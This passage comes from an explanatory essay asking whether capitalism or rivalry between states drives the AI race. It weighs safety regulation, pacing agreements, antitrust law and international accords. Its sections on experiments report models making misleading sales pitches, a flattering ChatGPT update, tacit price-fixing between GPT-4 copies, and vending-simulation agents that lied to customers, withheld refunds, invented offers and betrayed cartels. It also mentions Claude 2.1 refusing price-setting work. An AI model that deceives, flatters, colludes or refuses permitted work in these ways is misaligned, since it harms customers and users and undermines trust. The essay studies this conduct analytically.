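It's harder to say that *competition* caused the changes, because El and Zou didn't train a comparison model on, say, pitches picked at random or pitches that an audience rated one at a time. This gap matters because Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased although its sales hardly did, so something about the training other than success with customers may have made its pitches less accurate.

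The simulated customers also had no way to punish a lie. They never received the product, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone or leave a bad review. Ricard's honest merchant would have had little reason to be honest with them. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, but they too saw only the descriptions. Their choices confirm that the model had become more persuasive, but the test didn't measure how they would have reacted to discovering a false claim.

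Training a model this way takes only an hour or two on a single chip, and its effects last, unlike those of five minutes of competition in an experiment on people. But El and Zou tested the models only on the kinds of task they were trained for. A disposition such as acquisitiveness carries over from one situation to another, so to find out whether the models had acquired anything like one, someone would have to check whether they also became less honest when they weren't selling anything.

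### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on the approval of real people. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI didn't want.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The click signal is an example of a proxy score, like the one in Pinter's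 model, being used to train a real product.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and it sided with the users. It later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it had changed its mind because of feedback and its own monitoring. That night it added instructions to the model's prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Returning customers can therefore correct a company, which El and Zou's simulated customers couldn't do, although in this case their clicks had also helped cause the problem.

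Training changed the model in the GPT-4o update, but it is uncertain how much users' thumb ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also did not mention rival companies. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A company might do that because dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot, but a charity with no competitors could make the same mistake if it judged its work by thumb ratings.

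### Two sellers who never speak

Other researchers have made existing models compete without further training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each copy received both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The copies couldn't communicate, and neither was told that its rival was an AI.

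The "TOP PRIORITY" in their prompts was to maximise the user's long-run profit. One version added that the model should not take actions that undermine profitability, and the other added that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither mentioned cooperating with the rival.

Each product cost 1 to make. Two firms that competed only once would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. With the reminder about undercutting, prices averaged 1.69 near the end. With the other prompt, prices were higher and profits came close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues repeated that version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, which charged 1.79 on average.

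The researchers also returned to earlier rounds and replaced a copy's notes with a single sentence. The copy charged more when the sentence was about avoiding a price war and less when it was about undercutting the rival.

The high prices hurt customers, but nobody lied to them. Customers would have gained if the two copies had competed harder, so this is not a case of competition making conduct worse. The high prices might not last. When one copy had the cautious prompt and the other had the reminder about undercutting, the undercutter earned more, so sellers who imitate the higher earner might bring prices back down.

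Language models can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which models that ran profit-seeking firms came to specialise in different goods, again without communicating.

However, a prompt's effect depends on the model. In a preliminary test with only one seller, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue setting prices in two of three runs. In one refusal, its stated objection was that its advice might take advantage of consumers.

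### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, which tests AI models, gives them more opportunity to lie in its Vending-Bench simulation. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year, negotiating with suppliers and answering customers. The prompt tells it to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt also threatened to shut down agents that made too little money, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company.

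Claude Opus 4.6 misled customers even without rivals. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". In the Arena, it agreed with a competitor to fix the price of bottled water.

In July 2026 the Arena's contestants were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reece (2026) quotes a report that all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately undercut them at $2.14. TechFeed reports that Sol finished the year with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

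Models don't always need to deceive to win. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's findings, reports that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deceiving anyone, while Opus lied. If so, competition didn't force Opus to lie, whatever its prompt said about winning.

Being told to do whatever it takes is a weak excuse for the models, because an employee who cheats a customer on those instructions still shows what he is willing to do. A better excuse is that the models may have treated the test as a game, in which lying can be as innocent as bluffing at poker. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says that they knew it was a simulation, but also reports that one of Andon Labs' founders doubts that models can reliably tell simulations from reality.

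Retail Systems adds that models misbehave more in the Arena than alone. Even if this is true, the Arena creates opportunities for misconduct as well as competitive pressure, because a model can't form a cartel by itself. A fairer comparison would count only misconduct possible in both versions, such as withholding refunds, and would run both again with a prompt that asks the model to make a profit honestly.

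Models from the same company have also behaved differently from one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, and that testers found none of the earlier models' deception. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist. It also reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

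If the prompts were much the same, these differences must come largely from training. But developers train a model for many purposes, so the vending tests can't show that competitive reward made any model willing to lie. Those tests, like the pricing experiments, show how finished models respond to a prompt and a rival. The evidence that training changes a model comes from El and Zou's experiment and OpenAI's update, both of which rewarded the model for an audience's approval.

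Competition between developers could still affect which behaviours they keep in their models. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but made less money. If businesses choose AI agents by how much the agents earn, Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the earlier behaviour, unless agents can win honestly, as GPT-5.5 did.

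## Is capitalism the cause, or rivalry of any kind?

A government laboratory has no customers, so it wouldn't have a commercial reason to tolerate dishonest AI agents. But governments without private capital have also raced against rivals and hidden the dangers from people living nearby. If military rivalry would drive the same race as the pursuit of profit, abolishing private ownership won't stop it.

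### Races without shareholders

After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of building a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. The plutonium for the first bomb, tested in August 1949, came from the Mayak plant in the Urals. From 1949 the plant's managers released radioactive waste into the Techa River without telling the villagers who drank from it. In 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded and contaminated a large area. The government didn't publicly admit the explosion until 1989.

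The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is an even harder case for anyone who blames capitalism. In 1972 the country signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were lying. A country can therefore keep racing after its rival has stopped if it doesn't believe the rival has.

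A reader of Lovely's Jacobin article objected that a socialist world would have pursued powerful AI too, and no more safely. The reader cited the Soviet accidents at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl, and added that in 1980 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States did.

Communist states have also been rivals. China built its own bomb after falling out with the Soviet Union, and the two countries fought on their border in 1969. A Marxist could plausibly argue that the Soviet Union armed itself in 1945 only because capitalist states threatened it, but that would not explain the later rivalry between two communist states.

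These cases show that a dangerous race doesn't require capitalism, but capitalism may still contribute to the present one. Similarly, smoking can cause lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it.

### The United States and China

Rivalry between states is already part of the AI race. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise China could pull ahead and dominate democracies militarily. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied to Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The Decoder, a news site, had earlier found "Cold War logic in AI clothing" in an essay Amodei published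 in June.

Amodei's limit is stricter than it sounds. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. They can use those eight months only once. He hopes that slowing down will buy "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities, so a Chinese project moving at its old speed would get there first by at least four months. American companies would need a longer lead, a slower China, or an agreement. (The sum is less alarming if Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American models, because slowing the leader would then slow the followers too.)

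Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that nobody has explained what "leading in AI" means. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories. A better model also doesn't make drones, because people still have to mine the minerals and build the aircraft. He also notes that Amodei fears AI may escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes AI will obey whichever government owns it.

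Bauschard's most worrying point is that a large American lead could cause a war. If China's leaders thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might act against Taiwan or American AI projects before that happened, even if they had no hope of taking the lead themselves.

None of this depends on anyone making a profit. But most of the organisations doing the work in both countries are companies, and critical theorists have an explanation for that.

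### What is specific to capitalism?

Two Marxist historians made the best case that market competition differs from other kinds of rivalry. Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that capitalism began in the English countryside, where many farmers rented land at rates that depended on what other tenants would pay. A tenant who farmed less productively than his neighbours could lose his lease. French peasants more often held their land securely, so they could feed themselves first and sell what was left over. Ellen Meiksins Wood developed the argument in *The Origin of Capitalism*. She said that people had traded for thousands of years, mostly using the market as an opportunity, but that under capitalism they depend on it and have to compete.

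Other historians dispute how different England was, but the distinction is useful wherever capitalism began. English tenants had to compete even if they didn't hate or fear one another, as long as their landlords would accept a better offer. No tenant could reach an agreement with every farmer who might want his land. States, by contrast, race in a few fields against a few enemies. The Soviet Union could have closed its anthrax plants and survived, and it would have saved money.

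Market dependence explains why AI companies must sell something, but not why they must build systems more intelligent than people, since they could sell better versions of the systems they already have. Critical theorists also need to include investors' expectations to explain that.

Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.4 trillion. If buyers wanted a return of 8 per cent a year and expected no growth, the company would have to make $112 billion in profit every year, more than the revenue it was earning in October. So buyers have paid for products that don't exist yet. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting before the sale of a possible market worth $30 trillion, and according to Quartz, Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in January. Nobody at Mayak owed investors a return like that. Still, Anthropic's investors can't demand their money back if it disappoints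 them, and the founders can outvote them, so their main leverage is refusing to provide more.

Governments also depend on successful companies. The sociologist Fred Block argued in 1977 that officials tend to protect business even when nobody lobbies them, because falling investment means fewer jobs, less tax revenue and angry voters. In an AI race, governments depend on companies for military technology as well.

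An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of capitalism from those of rivalry with China. The order lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for security risks before release. The government had considered requesting 90 days, but Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it settled on a month and that companies can decline to take part. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Trump delayed signing the stricter version after industry pushback, including from the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Newsday reports Trump's own explanation that such a policy could dull America's technological edge. Both reports may be accurate, because a president worried about China will be inclined to listen when companies that want fewer rules bring it up.

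We can roughly separate the two causes by imagining the AI race without each of them. Without capitalism, governments might still build AI for war, espionage and research, and would still fear coming second. But they would have little reason to sell companionship to lonely people, and no share price to defend. Without rivalry between states, companies would still race for customers, but a government could slow them all down without worrying about China. So capitalism best explains who is competing today, who pays for the race and what they sell, while any serious rivalry can explain why nobody wants to stop first.

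Capitalism probably also makes the race faster. A planned economy could spend a fifth of its income on computing power, but the officials in charge would gain little personally if the investment succeeded. Private investors keep the profits, so they don't need to be ordered to invest. Lovely adds that governments have to balance growth and military advantage against stability and popular support, while companies can concentrate on profit. This seems right for most technologies but is less convincing for weapons, on which governments have often spent lavishly.

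A 1975 conference offers modest evidence that commerce makes restraint harder. Biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on safety rules for their own experiments. They were rivals too, since each wanted to publish first. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* draws the lesson that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. However, the biologists gave up less than an AI company would, and no government thought their experiments would decide a war.

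Some writers don't separate capitalism from rivalry as causes. A. Nobody's *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* blames capitalism for the race, but also says that governments would build AGI secretly for military superiority and that no nation would agree to stop. If governments would act this way, ending capitalism wouldn't prevent extinction.

### Rules that bind every company

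The Staffordshire potters' argument for a law also applies to AI. Following safety rules stops being a disadvantage if every developer has to follow them, as the Indian newspaper Financial Express points out.

Amodei has moved towards this position. In June he said that the government should have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and that democratic countries coordinate the pace of development, then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He meant a pace that gives companies enough time to make their models safe, and he said explicitly that he did not mean halting progress.

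On 30 November he outlined a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's.
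4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
5. Regulators would stop companies from going past certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match.

The waiting period shows why a company would more readily accept a rule that also binds its rivals than make the same promise alone. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 March and its rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April.

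| Who waits | The leader starts using its model for AI research | The rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 March | 1 April |
| Only the leader, for 75 days | 15 May | 1 April |
| Both companies, for 75 days | 15 May | 15 June |
| Only the leader, for 14 days | 15 March | 1 April |

A leader that waits 75 days alone falls six weeks behind its rival. If the rival waits too, the leader keeps its lead and the public gets 75 days to discover problems. But the leader can wait 14 days alone and still be ahead, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

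Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the offer to slowing down to 85. If AI needed six more generations to reach a level at which it could take over, the wait would add only 84 days in total. Anthropic also took a larger step by delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares were up about 8 per cent that morning. This suggests that investors didn't think Amodei had conceded much, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

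Häggström's objection is weaker against the proposed law, since a wait of 60 to 90 days could be extended and regulators could stop a model altogether. It is uncertain whether they would, because Amodei didn't propose specific thresholds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that the risk reports and tests would have "teeth", since a company could write a report that met the rules but revealed little.

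Common rules also don't remove the desire for profit, so companies will look for ways around them and lobby to weaken them. This is less of a problem if breaking the rules is expensive. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause carelessly, even when they follow the law, and would let American states impose stricter rules. Both would give companies reasons to be careful where the regulator has missed something.

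Some people think regulation would unfairly benefit Amodei's company, Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply, and that the rules would crush start-ups. Amodei's proposal partly answers this by exempting smaller companies, but a start-up would lose the exemption at about the time it grew large enough to threaten Anthropic.

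Others think he asks for too little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar says, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." A ban would remove both the reward for building such AI and the lead that rivals could gain, so companies would have much less reason to race. It would be harder to enforce for models near the limit, because somebody would have to decide whether each one was too powerful.

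### Could the companies simply agree?

AI companies don't necessarily need a law to slow down together, since they could sign a contract to do so. Such a contract might be illegal in the United States.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal in themselves, regardless of any benefits. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court decided that a pacing agreement was simply a restriction on output, the safety argument would probably not make it legal.

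The Supreme Court rejected a version of that argument in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, saying that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the society couldn't defend itself by claiming that competition was bad.

According to the guide, companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable. That would barely reduce the pressure to race, because they are competing over the timetable. An existing law that protects joint research gives them only partial protection.

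*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, set out four ways for developers to stop when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, let a single auditor test all their models and pause if any failed, or pause because the law required it. Public pressure is legally the simplest option but leaves each company free to continue. A legal requirement removes the need for a private agreement but depends on a legislature willing to pass it.

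Amodei says that some kinds of coordination will need the government to mediate or to waive competition law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to release fewer models can look just like an agreement to keep prices high. A waiver could be limited to specific safety measures, require a public official to attend the companies' discussions, and expire after a year.

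Competition law also complicates the claim that competition compels firms to act as they do. When executives say that competition prevents them from slowing down together, part of the obstacle is a statute that legislators could amend, which makes it harder to treat the pressure as a law of capitalism. But a waiver would only permit an agreement, and a permitted agreement can still fail. The Blackburn mill owners faced no competition law when theirs fell apart.

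### What competition is good for

Competition law exists because competition protects people, and defenders of markets can apply the same reasoning to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that much of Anthropic's work on preventing catastrophes has also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which helped it win large companies as customers. A bank that wants AI to handle payments needs a model that does so reliably, however capable it is otherwise. If Anthropic let its standards slip, the bank could switch to a competitor.

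Competition also limits how much power any one developer has. If a single company owned the only capable AI, it could decide who got to use it and what they paid, and a government that depended on the company might be afraid to regulate it. Rivals have a reason to expose one another's mistakes, and employees who object to their company's conduct can move to another. Merging the companies would end the race between them but would also remove these protections.

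Customers do less to keep a product safe when the danger falls on someone else or when they can't see it. Homeland Security Newswire notes that in the Boeing 737 Max disaster, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. Airlines had good reason to want safe aircraft, but they found out too late. The market and regulators eventually made Boeing pay heavily and fix the aircraft. Correction after the fact is much less reassuring for a technology whose first accident might be too severe to recover from.

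The defender's case is therefore strong against monopoly but weak against safety rules, because companies can compete while following the same rules, as hauliers do under a shared speed limit. Karpf, a critic of the AI companies, makes the compatible point that regulations shape market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unwanted hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee these three layers of control.

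The six signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose both. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

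The companies have since set dates for carrying out the accord. They met government officials on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

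This could reduce carelessness. A company that didn't know its agents could reach the internet might find out from an auditor. But the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so a company that knowingly takes a risk to stay ahead still has the same reason to take it.

Auditors could still help indirectly by checking that companies keep any agreement to slow down, but they would need access and independence to do so. thezvi says the companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Ordinary companies pay their auditors too, but an evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to recommend that its client stop.

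### An agreement between states

One country's rules don't bind its foreign rivals. If fear of China drives American policy, and fear of the United States drives Chinese policy, only an agreement between them can remove the reason both give for hurrying.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union spent years breaking the treaty on biological weapons, which had no system of inspections. But in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. One country was capitalist and the other was not, and each still distrusted the other. So states can stop racing in a particular field without first changing their economies or becoming friends.

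AI is harder to inspect than missiles. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that runs a shopping site, and inspectors who could tell the difference might also learn valuable secrets. Under an agreement that stopped the most capable systems, countries would also lose some of the benefits of those systems, and the United States would give up its lead. The agreement might also give governments surveillance powers they could misuse.

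By December the two governments had got as far as a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes it, and wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions might lengthen the American lead and give American companies more time to be careful. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should cooperate with a slowdown meant to keep it behind.

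### Who should own the machines?

Lovely and other socialists want the public, rather than investors, to control AI. This is the natural remedy if capitalism is the cause. A publicly owned developer wouldn't need to justify a share price or keep lonely people subscribed, and a country with one developer would have no domestic race. If machines eventually did most of the work, the public would also own what they produced.

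But Mayak was publicly owned. Public ownership would not reduce the fear of foreign rivals, and might increase it by putting AI under officials whose job is to guard against other countries. It could also weaken safety rules because the government would be regulating itself, as it did at Mayak, where villagers on the Techa River couldn't sue the plant or vote out the people who ran it.

Socialists can fairly reply that they want democratic control, which the Soviet Union never had. Democracy would help, but it wouldn't be enough. In December 1949 the American government secretly released radioactive iodine from its Hanford plutonium plant, and people who lived downwind didn't find out until 1986. They could vote throughout that time, but they couldn't vote against something they didn't know about. So public ownership would also need independent inspectors, a free press and courts that can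 rule against the state. And it would have to avoid giving one government an automated workforce and army.

Citizens could control AI companies democratically without owning them, by electing legislators who license data centres, tax the profits and decide which systems nobody may build. The industry would remain mostly capitalist, so this wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to such large private fortunes. But it would deal with much of the danger if the companies didn't first capture the legislators.

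### People who could bear to come second

In *To Have or to Be?* Fromm argued that humanity's survival had come to depend on people becoming less greedy and more loving. He thought that character would change only if the economy changed with it, and his proposals included a guaranteed income and a say for workers in running their firms.

A change of character would do little for an executive who already hates the race but feels unable to leave it. It would also be far too slow. If character forms in childhood, the first people raised under Fromm's reforms would become executives in about forty years, while Amodei is worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

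But none of the other remedies affects how much people mind coming second, and *Racing to the Precipice* found that this also affects the danger. An American who thinks a Chinese victory would end civilisation will accept risks that he would never accept to beat Canada. Some of that fear may be justified, and no treaty can make people stop feeling it. Inspections that show a rival is keeping its word might reduce it much sooner than Fromm's new society would.
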